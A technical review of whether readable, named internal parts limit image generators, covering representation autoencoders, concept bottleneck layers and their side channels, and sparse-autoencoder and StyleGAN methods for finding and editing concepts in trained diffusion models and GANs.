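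ImageNet is a convenient test case because its pictures come in fixed categories. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) moved to free-form prompts. They trained diffusion models of 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters using either SigLIP-2, a vision encoder trained with text, or FLUX's autoencoder. In the main comparison, the SigLIP-2 version learned 4 times faster as measured by GenEval, an object-focused test of whether pictures match their prompts, and it stayed ahead at every model size. When the researchers continued training on a small set of high-quality pictures, the FLUX version deteriorated after 64 epochs, apparently because it was memorizing the pictures, while the SigLIP-2 version declined only mildly through 256 epochs.

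The semantic version lost the most fidelity on text. Its rFID on images of text was 1.62, against 0.64 for FLUX's autoencoder, even after Tong and colleagues added such images to the decoder's training data. On ImageNet the scores were closer, at 0.44 and 0.29.

Other designers keep the autoencoder's own latents and align them with a vision encoder, training them so that the encoder's features can be predicted from them. *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026) tested this alignment at several stages of the encoder and found that it works best when applied directly to the compressed latents. *VFM-VAE* (2025) builds the autoencoder around a pretrained vision model. Combined with alignment inside the diffusion network, it reached an FID of 2.22 in 64 epochs, matching a baseline that needed 480.

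### Getting the detail back

The frozen encoder contains much of the missing detail. Its last layer mainly describes content, while earlier layers keep more texture and fine spatial structure. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added up the features of the last $K$ layers of DINOv3, a newer encoder in the same family. Using 23 layers raised PSNR from the original design's 18.93 to 27.03, and a linear probe still classified images about as accurately as with one layer.

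Adding layers did not bring a matching improvement in generation. Without guidance, FID worsened from 1.50 with one layer to 3.01 with 23. With guidance, seven layers gave the best FID, 1.06, compared with 1.25 for 23 layers. On text prompts, the improved design scored 62.4 on GenEval after the first stage of training, compared with 41.7 for FLUX's autoencoder. After fine-tuning, the scores were 82.7 and 78.3, which means that much of the early advantage came from faster learning.

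The worse generation with 23 layers looks like the old trade-off again, in which more detail makes latents harder to model. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, blame the way the latents meet the decoder. Every generated latent contains some error, and the decoder magnifies errors in some directions more than in others. For small errors, the expected squared pixel error is roughly

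$$\text{tr}(G_D\,C_G)$$

where $C_G$ describes the size of the generator's errors in each direction and $G_D$ the decoder's sensitivity to them. Suppose there are two directions, with sensitivities of 9 and 1. If the generator's errors have a variance of 1 in both, the pixel error is 10. If the variances are 0.5 and 1.5, it is 6, although the total error in the latents is the same. Ordinary diffusion training counts errors in all directions equally, so nothing pushes it towards the better arrangement.

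Du and colleagues tested this while keeping the information in the 23-layer latents fixed. In one experiment, they replaced only the decoder with one trained on random subsets of the layers, which made it less sensitive to inconsistencies between them. With the same generated latents, the new decoder improved the unguided FID from 3.01 to 2.21. In a second experiment, they kept the decoder and trained the diffusion model on the output of the decoder's first linear step, which stretches the directions that affect the pixels more. Reconstructions stayed identical, and the guided FID improved from 1.25 to 1.07.

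The second method gave an FID of 0.984 when applied to seven layers. The extra detail therefore still worsens FID, but about half of that effect with guidance came from the choice of coordinates. These differences are small, and Singh and colleagues warn that small gains in FID may be a poor guide to practical use. The gain in fidelity is easier to interpret, because the 23-layer version now generates about as well as the original seven-layer one and reconstructs pictures 4.5 decibels better.

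Several designs instead pair semantic features with a second set of latents for detail. *DINO-Tok* (2025) adds features from a shallow layer, and *DC-SAE* (2026) adds a separate pixel encoder with no semantic constraint, because semantic features reconstruct poorly under heavy compression. *SeFi-Image* (2026) generates a small semantic latent first and uses it to guide the texture. In its experiments, this made the texture latents easier to learn without worsening reconstruction.

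### When borrowed structure holds a model back

The features a vision encoder captures may not be the ones a generator needs. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026) studies REPA, a method that pulls a diffusion network's internal activations towards an outside encoder's features. Replacing the DINOv2 encoder with stronger ones made the pictures worse. For video, aligning with V-JEPA 2, a video encoder, gave worse results than no alignment.

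Self-Flow is an alternative that uses no outside encoder. It adds more noise to some parts of the picture than to others, and trains the model to predict the activations that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from a cleaner version of the picture. To do this, the model has to infer the noisier parts from the rest. With text prompts, Self-Flow reached an FID of 3.61 (lower is better), against 3.92 for REPA and 4.08 for plain training, and its lead over REPA widened as the models grew.

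Singh and colleagues found the opposite pattern for representation autoencoders, where stronger encoders generally helped. Their comparison of 27 encoders suggests an explanation. When the generator works directly in the encoder's feature space, encoders that recognise categories well give better pictures. For REPA with ordinary latents, such encoders give, if anything, worse pictures, and how well the encoder captures spatial structure matters much more than recognition accuracy.

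Self-Flow offers some support for premise 2, since structure that the model developed during its own training did better than structure imported from outside. But the training objective still pushed the model towards that structure, and the model trained without any such push came last on text-to-image generation.

### Turning the red cube green

Suppose an editor has DINOv2's features for the picture of the red cube and the blue ball, and wants to make the cube green. The cube's box covers 4 by 4 patches, which are represented by 12,288 unlabeled numbers. Changing only those numbers might not be enough, because the encoder is a transformer and mixes information between patches. The ball's features may therefore also contain traces of the red cube.

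The editor would then need to know how these numbers represent green, which researchers have worked out for pixel-like latents. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) finds that colours in FLUX's latent space form a double cone like the one behind many colour pickers, organized by hue, saturation and lightness. Software can use this structure to change colours without further training. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) computes a set of colour directions for FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. To transfer colours to a particular object, its method decodes the unfinished picture and runs a separate segmentation program to find the object. Researchers had to study the finished autoencoders to find these directions, which nobody had designed to be readable.

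Semantic features look less promising for this edit. *Structure-preserving Feature Alignment for Old Photo Colorization* (2025) reports that DINO, from the same family of encoders, responds almost identically to a colour photograph and its grey version. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) finds that DINOv2's features help to predict an object's typical colour even when the picture is grey. Some of what looks like "red" in the features of a fire engine may therefore only indicate that the object is a fire engine. A cube is an easier case because it has no typical colour. The features must contain some information about its actual colour, since the decoder can restore it, but that information is probably faint and spread over many numbers.

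Even if the editor found the right change, the decoder would still alter the ball and the table slightly when it reconstructed the image. *RPiAE* (2026) argues more generally that frozen encoders preserve semantic structure but reconstruct less faithfully, which hurts editing. In the company's comparison of four latent spaces, the one organized most clearly by content would probably be the worst for changing one thing and leaving the rest alone.

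A network can easily read the same features. Tong and colleagues used a language model trained on SigLIP-2's features to judge whether newly generated latents matched the prompt, without first decoding them into pixels. Keeping the best 4 of every 32 candidates raised one model's GenEval score from 53.2 to 64.3. This method helps select good latents, but it doesn't give people a way to correct bad ones.

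Dieleman connects ease of modelling to V-information, a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing ability can extract. This also explains how a latent space can be well organized for a network but unreadable to a person. A computer can easily find an image's category with a linear probe, which adds up hundreds of weighted numbers, but a person looking at the same numbers learns almost nothing.

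### Lost information and lost capability

To conclude from premise 3 that readability reduces capability, we must assume that losing information makes a generator worse. Representation autoencoders are a counterexample to that assumption. Zheng and colleagues made their generator use a feature space that discards fine detail, and the generator learned faster and made better pictures than the same design did on complete pixels. The loss did harm tasks that needed the missing detail, such as lettering and faithful editing. So a defender of premise 3 would have to show that named parts discard something the generator needs.

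Good results with DINOv2 don't establish that named parts wouldn't harm a generator. DINOv2's features have no number for "red" or "left", and its training never required any. Reserving a number for each concept would be a different and perhaps much tighter constraint.

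## Concept bottlenecks: what it costs to build named parts into the network

A concept bottleneck is a layer that reserves a part for each concept on a fixed list, such as "smiling" or "wavy hair". Researchers first used these layers in classifiers, where a model for recognising birds, for example, had to predict the wing colour and beak shape before the species. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to image generators. They trained generators with and without the layer, so their work is the most direct test of whether named parts reduce what a generator can do.

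Image quality hardly changed, but the layer also had an unnamed part, and quality collapsed when the researchers removed it. The drawbacks of named parts therefore depend on what the unnamed part does and whether it interferes with the named ones.

### How the named layer works

The layer sits partway through the generator. In a VAE it is the first layer of the decoder, and in a diffusion model it follows the middle block of the network. The layers before it produce a list of activations, $h$, which nobody can read. From $h$, a small network computes two vectors for each concept $i$, one for the concept's presence ($w_i^+$) and one for its absence ($w_i^-$). A second small network uses both vectors to estimate the probability $\hat c_i$ that the picture will show the concept. The layer then passes on a blend of the two:

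$$w_i = \hat c_i\, w_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\, w_i^-$$

No list of concepts covers everything in a face, so the layer also computes a side channel, an extra vector $w_{k+1}$ for whatever the $k$ named concepts leave out. The later layers generate the image from all $k+1$ vectors.

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$$

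The task loss is the generator's ordinary objective. The concept loss penalises probabilities that disagree with the labels of the training pictures. The orthogonality loss is the average absolute cosine similarity between the side channel's vector and each named vector. It is meant to stop the side channel from repeating what the named parts contain.

A user reads the layer by looking at the probabilities. If "smiling" is at 0.95, the face should be smiling. To remove the smile, the user sets that number to 0, which turns the blend into $w_i^-$, and the later layers redraw the face. The rest of the face should stay the same because the other vectors don't change.

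The probabilities can also expose errors in the training data. Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels of two painters, Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, in one training set. The model then generated images in the wrong style whenever they switched on either painter's concept, and the probabilities pointed to the mislabelled concept.

The main practical burden is labelling the training pictures, though in a test on faces, a model with labels for about 20% of them was as easy to steer as one with labels for all of them.

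### Image quality and control

Ismail and colleagues measured FID on CelebA faces, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. One of their generators was StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the GAN's pictures from real ones, and it produces each picture in a single pass.

| Generator | FID without the layer | FID with the layer |
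|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, faces | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Diffusion model, faces | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| VAE, faces | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| StyleGAN2, birds | 16.4 | 16.7 |

Differences this small mean little because FID tracks image quality loosely. The researchers also trained a StyleGAN2 with eight named concepts on 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images of faces. A diffusion model with 155 concepts, covering artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters, took 240 GPU-hours to train. The evidence for the image quality of these larger models is a set of sample pictures.

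The scores also provide little evidence about flexibility, because these experiments held out no combinations of concepts from training. The table is good evidence that the layer didn't spoil familiar kinds of picture, but it doesn't cover unfamiliar ones.

Control was harder than quality. For each concept, the researchers trained a classifier with at least 98% accuracy and collected 1,000 generated pictures in which the classifier didn't find the concept. They then switched the concept on and counted how many of the new pictures showed it. The comparison models received the concepts as labels or, for diffusion, through guidance. The table gives the success rates on faces in per cent.

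| Generator | 8 concepts | 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| GAN with labels (ACGAN) | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| GAN with the concept layer | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion with classifier-free guidance | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion with the concept layer | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| VAE with labels | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| VAE with the concept layer | 16.3 | 15.5 |

The concept layer gave the best results in every overall comparison, and its performance dropped only slightly when the number of concepts grew from 8 to 40. But even with the best model, about three quarters of the edits failed. Its success rate was 54% for "male", 26% for "smiling" and 8% for "mouth open". The GAN with labels did better on "mouth open", at 14%, and on changing five concepts at once, at 55% compared with 36%.

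The researchers edited "male" and "smiling" in 50 faces from the VAE and judged by eye that the result matched the edit 87% of the time. In the classifier test, the same model's success rates for those two concepts were only 14% and 19%. Part of the gap may arise because the classifier test used only pictures that initially lacked the concept, which are harder to edit.

### What the side channel is for

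When Ismail and colleagues removed the side channel from their GAN, its FID rose to 44.1. The first table doesn't include this GAN, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but every face generator in the table had an FID below 10.

A strict layer of named units does this damage because it passes on too little information. Eight yes-or-no units could specify at most $2^8 = 256$ different faces for the later layers to draw. Forty units would allow about a trillion, but none would record which way the head is turned or what is behind it. Premises 1 and 3 of the argument for a trade-off both hold here, since a limited set of named parts leaves out information that the generator needed. Adding one unnamed vector restored nearly all of the quality, so the loss comes from having *only* named parts. With that vector added, however, a person can no longer read everything the generator is about to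 draw.

Removing the side channel also made control worse, lowering the average success rate from 25.6% to 16.5%. This is surprising, since one might expect the named parts to matter more without it. The likely reason is that each named part is a vector computed from $h$ and can hold far more than a yes or a no. Without a side channel to hold pose and background, training will encode them in the vectors for "smiling" and "wavy hair". Markham and colleagues' module for changing concepts had the same problem, because its concept vectors also had to encode an object's colour, which wasn't a named concept.

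Researchers call this leakage, meaning that one part of the representation carries information that belongs to another. Information can also leak the other way, from the named parts into the side channel. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge leakage as a limitation of their design.

### Switching off a smile

An invented example shows how a side channel can stop an edit from working even when training has gone perfectly. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The named part for "smiling" is $(1, 0)$ when the concept is on and $(-1, 0)$ when it is off. The side channel should contain only unnamed details, but it also encodes the smile, as $(0, 3)$ if $h$ describes a smiling face and $(0, -3)$ if not. The later layers add the first number of the named part to the second number of the side channel, and draw a smile if the total is positive.

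| Face described by $h$ | "Smiling" set to | Named part | Side channel | Total | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | on (no edit) | 1 | 3 | 4 | smile |
| Smiling | off | −1 | 3 | 2 | smile |
| Neutral | off (no edit) | −1 | −3 | −4 | no smile |
| Neutral | on | 1 | −3 | −2 | no smile |

In the second row the user has set "smiling" to 0, the layer displays 0, and the face smiles anyway.

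None of the three losses prevents this. The task loss is low because every unedited face comes out right, and the concept loss is low because the probabilities match the labels. The orthogonality loss is zero because $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ are at right angles, as are all the other pairs. But the sign of the side channel's second number still reveals whether the face is smiling. Two vectors can be at right angles within each picture and still vary together across pictures, and this loss measures only the angle.

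The loss penalizes some kinds of duplication, such as a side channel that copies the named vector. It seems to help in practice. Without it, the success rate of Ismail and colleagues' GAN fell from 25.6% to 19.9%.

Duplication does no harm if the later layers give the duplicate signal little weight. With 0.5 in the side channel instead of 3, switching the smile off would give a total of −0.5, and the smile would disappear. But ordinary training doesn't favor the smaller number. The two signals agree in every training picture, so the later layers can rely on either. They disagree only when somebody makes an edit, and this training contains no edits.

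A partial edit is harder to judge. Suppose the mouth relaxes but the cheeks stay raised and the eyes narrowed. If "smiling" means the whole expression, the side channel has leaked. If it means only the mouth, the edit correctly left the rest of the face alone. The label "smiling" doesn't specify which of these the user wanted.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

Training a large generator from scratch just to add a named layer takes a lot of computation. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead freeze a trained generator and insert a small autoencoder in the middle. Its encoder converts the generator's internal vector into concept scores plus 40 unnamed numbers, and its decoder converts these back into a vector for the rest of the generator. They train the autoencoder on pictures made by the generator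 and labelled by an existing classifier, so the method needs no real photographs and little or no human labelling. Training was 4 to 15 times faster than with the earlier approach.

The method also trains on edits. It changes a concept score at random, generates a picture from the result and uses the classifier to check that the picture shows the new value. In the invented example, this would add the second and fourth rows to the training data and penalise both. The later layers are frozen, so the autoencoder's decoder has to learn to produce a vector that removes the smile whatever the 40 unnamed numbers are.

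Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues report that their method improved control and the accuracy of the concept scores by about 25% on average over the earlier work, and they ran a large study with human judges to confirm that people saw the difference. But the bottleneck raised FID from 7.66 to 9.52, and the researchers describe a trade-off between quality and interpretability. They also could not reproduce the results of Ismail and colleagues. The two studies' FID figures are not comparable, because the earlier ones come from much smaller images.

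The larger increase makes sense because a generator trained together with its named layer can adapt to it, while a frozen generator can't adjust to vectors that differ from those it was trained on. In StyleGAN2 each of these vectors has 512 numbers, and passing them through a much smaller layer can lose detail. Some of the increase may therefore come from the layer's small size and the frozen generator rather than from the names. A control with the same number of unnamed units would separate these effects from the effect of the names.

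The same paper offers a second method, the concept controller, which only predicts the concepts from the generator's internal vector. To edit a picture, a program adjusts the vector step by step until the prediction changes. Nothing has to pass through the named scores, so unedited pictures stay exactly as they were. This means the controller is not a bottleneck, and its scores describe the model without being part of it. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) later applied both the concept controller and Ismail and colleagues' layer to molecule generators.

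### Eight concepts without a side channel

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoCo-Bot* that unnamed numbers undermine edits, so their system leaves them out. It also works with a frozen StyleGAN2. For each of eight concepts, it learns an energy, a score for how well a given internal vector fits the requested value. To make a face, it starts from a random vector and repeatedly moves it in the direction that improves the sum of the eight scores. StyleGAN2 then turns the vector into a picture.

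On 5,000 generated faces, the pictures matched the requested concepts 75.70% of the time, compared with 74.38% for Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues' autoencoder. FID was 9.74, compared with 9.77. This appears to refute the claim that a generator needs a side channel, since removing it made neither score worse.

Eight concepts can't specify a face, so the unnamed details come from the random starting vector and from StyleGAN2, which already turns almost any reasonable vector into a convincing person. Kim and colleagues write that all information passes through the concepts alone, but the sampler works on the whole vector throughout, so there is still a side channel, now in a different place and filled with fresh noise.

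One advantage of using fresh noise is that it contains no particular smile, so it can't conflict with a request the way the stored face did in the example. The advantage disappears when a user wants to edit an existing face, because the model then needs some representation of that person's identity, pose and background, and that representation can also include the smile.

Removing the side channel also raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, and the gain should have been much larger if the side channel had been the main obstacle to control. The evidence that CoCo-Bot has no leakage consists of example pictures. Its method for switching a concept off is also weak by design. It gives that concept's score a weight of −0.001, compared with 1 for a concept that is on, so switching off "smiling" barely pushes the face away from a smile.

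### Bottlenecks in diffusion models

Diffusion models give information more ways to bypass the concept layer. The usual network for them, the U-Net, shrinks the noisy picture in stages and then enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry detail straight across. If the concept layer follows the middle block, as in Ismail and colleagues' design, these connections bypass it. The noisy picture also carries information past the layer. Once the early steps have begun to draw a smile, every later step receives that smile as part of its input, whatever the value of the smile unit. These bypasses may help explain why the diffusion model was the hardest of the three kinds to steer.

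*Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* similarly argues that named layers inside the network suit single-step generators such as GANs better than models that work through many steps. It therefore moves the named parts into the latent space, so that the diffusion process itself removes noise from channels that stand for concepts. It reports better control than earlier methods on faces and birds. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the named layer inside the U-Net. The network infers the concepts from the noisy picture unless the user supplies a list of target concepts.

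Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) tried to make the side channel readable in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They started with 65,536 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the activations of the image encoder that feeds UnCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that takes a picture as input. They kept the 30,000 features that were easiest to interpret and steer with, then added named units for concepts those features lacked. The unnamed side channel is then a long list of features, many of which a person can interpret, instead of a single opaque vector.

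With UnCLIP, the two measures of interpretability rose by about 59% and 10%, but the two measures of control each rose by less than 3%. In a different model, which describes pictures in words, the named units scored 0.32 for interpretability, against 0.24 for the discovered features that the researchers had kept. For control, the named units scored lower, at 0.23 against 0.26. This comparison slightly favors the discovered features, because the researchers had chosen them partly for how well they steer. Still, naming units helped more with reading the model than with editing its output. These scores don't measure the quality of ordinary pictures, so they don't show how much, if at all, such a layer would worsen a large generator's pictures.

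### Constraining the connections instead

Designers can also make a network more readable by restricting how its layers compute, without naming any parts. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Stable Diffusion from modules whose output can be traced back to the input. For each word of a prompt, the model can highlight the pixels that word influenced. The researchers report high-quality images, so such a constraint is at least workable in a text-to-image model. The highlights explain a finished picture but don't give the user a part to change.

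The clearest measurement of a trade-off between capability and interpretability comes from text models, not image generators. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving as few as about 1 in 1,000 nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections to trace. To measure interpretability, they took 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and counted the connections in the smallest part of the model that could do each one. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. At a fixed total size, zeroing more weights made the models easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Wider models predicted better at the same level of interpretability,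 and widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights.

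## Reading a model that was never constrained

The argument for a trade-off concerns readable parts that a designer imposes. Developers could avoid the trade-off by training a generator freely and then searching the finished network for readable structure. This doesn't change the trained weights, so it can't reduce what the model can do. Unlike the bottlenecks that Kulkarni and colleagues fitted to frozen generators, most post-hoc methods only observe the activations unless somebody wants an edit. But they may find too little structure, or structure that the model doesn't use.

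### Age, pose and smile in StyleGAN

Much of the early work used StyleGAN, the family of generators that later served in the concept-bottleneck experiments. StyleGAN turns random numbers into a style code $w$ of 512 numbers and feeds the same code into many of its layers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers. Yet researchers found directions in the space of codes that mainly change one property of a face, such as its age or the pose of the head. With $v$ for the direction and $\alpha$ for the size of the step, the edited code is

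$$w' = w + \alpha v$$

*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) reviews several ways of finding $v$. Some researchers used labels to find the direction from young faces to old ones, or from neutral faces to smiling ones. Others searched for directions without labels, then looked at how each one changed the pictures and named it.

To edit a real photograph this way, a program first has to find a code that reproduces it. Ordinary style codes can't reproduce every photograph accurately, so researchers gave each layer its own code and let the codes take any values. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels this means 18 codes, or 9,216 numbers instead of 512. The extra freedom makes the reconstruction more accurate but the edits worse. Tov and colleagues generated a car from an ordinary code and edited it successfully. They then fitted free codes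 to the original picture. The reconstructed car looked much like the original, but the same edits warped its shape.

This is because the generator trained only on ordinary codes, with the same code in every layer. It learned to produce realistic pictures in the region those codes occupy, so a small step from one code usually leads to another plausible car. Free codes can lie far outside that region. The fitting procedure makes one point there produce the right pixels, but nothing has made the neighbouring points produce realistic pictures. An edit moves the code to one of those neighbouring points. The codes that fit a photograph best tend to lie far out because they have to reproduce details that ordinary codes can't.

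Tov and colleagues tested this explanation by training an encoder to stay close to the ordinary codes. It outputs one code plus an offset for each further layer, and a penalty keeps the offsets small. A second network, trained to recognise genuine style codes, penalises codes that look unusual. The table compares this encoder with a version that has neither penalty. LPIPS measures how much each reconstruction differs from the original photograph, so lower is better. The last column comes from a study in which 87 people chose the more realistic of two edited pictures.

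| Subject | LPIPS, free codes | LPIPS, close codes | Preferred the edits from close codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 85.67% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 81.67% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 86.50% |

The better edits measurably reduced accuracy for horses but not for cars. In one example, the free codes kept a white horse's saddle but made its head unrealistic, while the close codes made the head realistic but lost the saddle. The study assessed only realism, so it doesn't establish that the edits left everything else unchanged. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports a similar conflict when a program spends longer fitting a code to a single photograph, and suggests overfitting as the cause.

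StyleGAN developed editable directions without any constraint on training, but they work well only on pictures that its ordinary codes can describe. A photographer who wants to keep every detail of a particular picture may have to use a code outside the ordinary ones, where the directions work less well.

### From activations to named features

Sparse autoencoders look for thousands of directions at once. They are based on the idea that a network stores more concepts in an activation than the activation has numbers. For example, an activation of two numbers could store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the direction of the activation identifies it, although neither number alone stands for any of the three.

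Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that can draw a picture in one to four steps. They first ran the model on 1.5 million captions and recorded what four of its blocks added to the running computation at each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. This gave 384 million activation vectors per block, each with 1,280 numbers.

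Next they trained a dictionary of 5,120 features for each block, four times as many as there are numbers in a vector. This is what makes the dictionary overcomplete. For an activation $h$, the encoder computes a strength $s_i$ for every feature and sets all but the $k$ largest to zero, with $k = 10$ in the basic version. The decoder then adds up the remaining features:

$$h' = b + \sum_i s_i f_i$$

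Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - h'\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|h - h'_{\text{aux}}\|^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, $h'_{\text{aux}}$ is a reconstruction made only from features that have stayed at zero for the last 10 million training examples, which gives unused features a chance to become useful.

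The features still have no names. To name one, researchers look at the pictures, or parts of pictures, where it is most active. If these all show beards, it is probably a beard feature.

The last step is to switch the feature on or off. Surkov and colleagues add a multiple of its direction to the original activation at chosen cells, or subtract it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + a f_i$$

They don't replace $h$ with the reconstruction $h'$, because that would also remove everything the dictionary failed to capture. At $k = 10$ the dictionaries explained between 58.8% and 73.7% of the variance in the activations, depending on the block.

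To measure control, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark with nine kinds of edit and 20 to 47 examples of each. In one, the model draws a bunny and a pig from the same noise. A program finds the features that distinguish them, then draws the bunny again with some of its features removed and some of the pig's added. For a given amount of change to the picture, editing features matched the new prompt better than swapping individual neurons or whole activations, except when the task was to delete an object. The deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

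Features from one block were the most useful for adding or changing objects, and features from another for changing colour, material, background and style. However, the method needs the activations from the pig picture, so it works only if the model can already draw the desired result. The benchmark is better evidence that the features hold the relevant information than that a user could find the right ones.

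### Position early, style later

A model that generates an image in many steps determines different aspects of it at different steps. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate dictionaries for the beginning, middle and end of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 steps. They named each feature automatically by checking which objects in the finished pictures overlapped with the cells where it was active.

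At the first step, the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable, but the active features could already be used to predict roughly where the objects would go. On average, the predicted and actual outlines overlapped on about 26% of their combined area. The accuracy had nearly stopped improving by the middle step.

Tinaz and colleagues then tried to place one of ten objects, such as a dog or a book, in a chosen quarter of the picture. In a second test, they tried to impose a style or setting, such as a cartoon look.

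| When they intervened | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit succeeded | Overall change from style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

A random position would be right 25% of the time, so late attempts to move objects had no effect. The standard for style was lenient, since any increase in CLIP similarity to the target counted as a success. The average increase was 0.021 for edits made in the middle but only 0.006 for late edits, which visibly changed only texture. Early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the style. In the running example, an editor would have to move the cube near the start and make it look painted around the middle.

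With separate dictionaries, nobody can follow one feature from step to step. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, instead trained one dictionary on whole sequences of activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Much of each activation is predictable from the one before, and an ordinary dictionary uses up features on this repeated content. They therefore subtracted the predictable part and trained on the rest:

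$$r_t = h_t - (W_t h_{t-1} + c_t)$$

where $W_t$ and $c_t$ give the best linear prediction. Their dictionary explained less of the raw activations than one trained without the subtraction, 47% against 58%, but more of what was new at each step, 31% against 18%. Its features were also more closely tied to a particular moment, and the researchers report that this carried over to a diffusion transformer. Even so, more than two thirds of the variance in the new content remained unexplained.

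### Asking for a "red dress" in a diffusion transformer

Xu and colleagues studied how to find the right feature. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and described each feature by the 64 image patches that activated it most. When a user types "red dress", the vision encoder SigLIP 2 finds the feature whose patches best match the phrase. Subtracting the vector for "dress" first works better because it focuses the search on redness. A segmentation program outlines the dress, and the method adds the feature's direction to the activations only inside that outline.

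The researchers tested this on 1,000 edits to colour, material, texture and similar properties. The table compares the best single feature for each model with two alternatives that use a prompt describing the desired picture. One generates a new picture from that prompt and the same noise. The other adds the full difference between the activations for the old and new prompts, again only inside the outline. "Gain" is the improvement in how well the target area matches the request, multiplied by 1,000, and "outside" is the LPIPS change to the rest of the picture.

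| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: outside | Nitro: gain | Nitro: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 0.39 | 36.4 | 0.29 |
| Full difference | 38.8 | 0.15 | 29.0 | 0.06 |
| Best single feature | 33.4 | 0.17 | 22.6 | 0.05 |

The best single feature achieved 86% of the gain from the full difference on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro. It also disturbed the surroundings much less than a new prompt did. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the most successful strength for every edit and used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results. Features that changed the target more did not consistently preserve the surroundings better. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because they select a feature by what activates it, while its side effects depend on what adding its direction does.

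A search of this kind can find only what the dictionary contains. Supervised versions start from a list of named concepts. *CASL* (2026) uses labels to align sparse units in a diffusion model with such concepts. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) gave each concept its own block of ten numbers and trained a decoder to turn these blocks into prompt embeddings for Stable Diffusion 3.5. They used only about 1,500 prompts and left out some combinations of hair colour, eye colour and scene. Changing the hair colour to create a missing combination worked in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, though edits sometimes altered other parts of the picture. The combinations were new to the small decoder but probably not to Stable Diffusion, so the result is little evidence of the generator's own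 ability to combine concepts.

### When are the recovered concepts the right ones?

Two dictionaries may describe the same activations equally well with different features. Locatello and colleagues raised this problem for disentangled latents with their rotation proof, and the problem also applies to post-hoc methods. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) propose to solve it with causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data.

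Kong and colleagues model a picture as a hierarchy, with text at the top, then abstract visual concepts, then more detailed ones, and finally pixels. A higher-level concept depends on its parts. Wheels, a frame and handlebars make a bicycle only in the right arrangement, so choosing "bicycle" restricts which arrangements are possible. They call this selection, and it explains why the parts fit together without a separate link between every pair.

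Their theorem makes four main assumptions about the true concepts:

- The concepts at each level, together with some independent noise, determine the picture, and the picture determines them.
- The probabilities involved vary smoothly.
- Changes to a higher-level concept affect its parts in enough different ways to tell the parts apart.
- For every part, there is a group of higher-level concepts that have that part in common and no other.

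"Bicycle" and "car" could satisfy the last assumption for wheels if wheels were the only part they shared. Kong and colleagues give a knight and his horse as a counterexample. If the two always appear together, a model will learn them as one concept.

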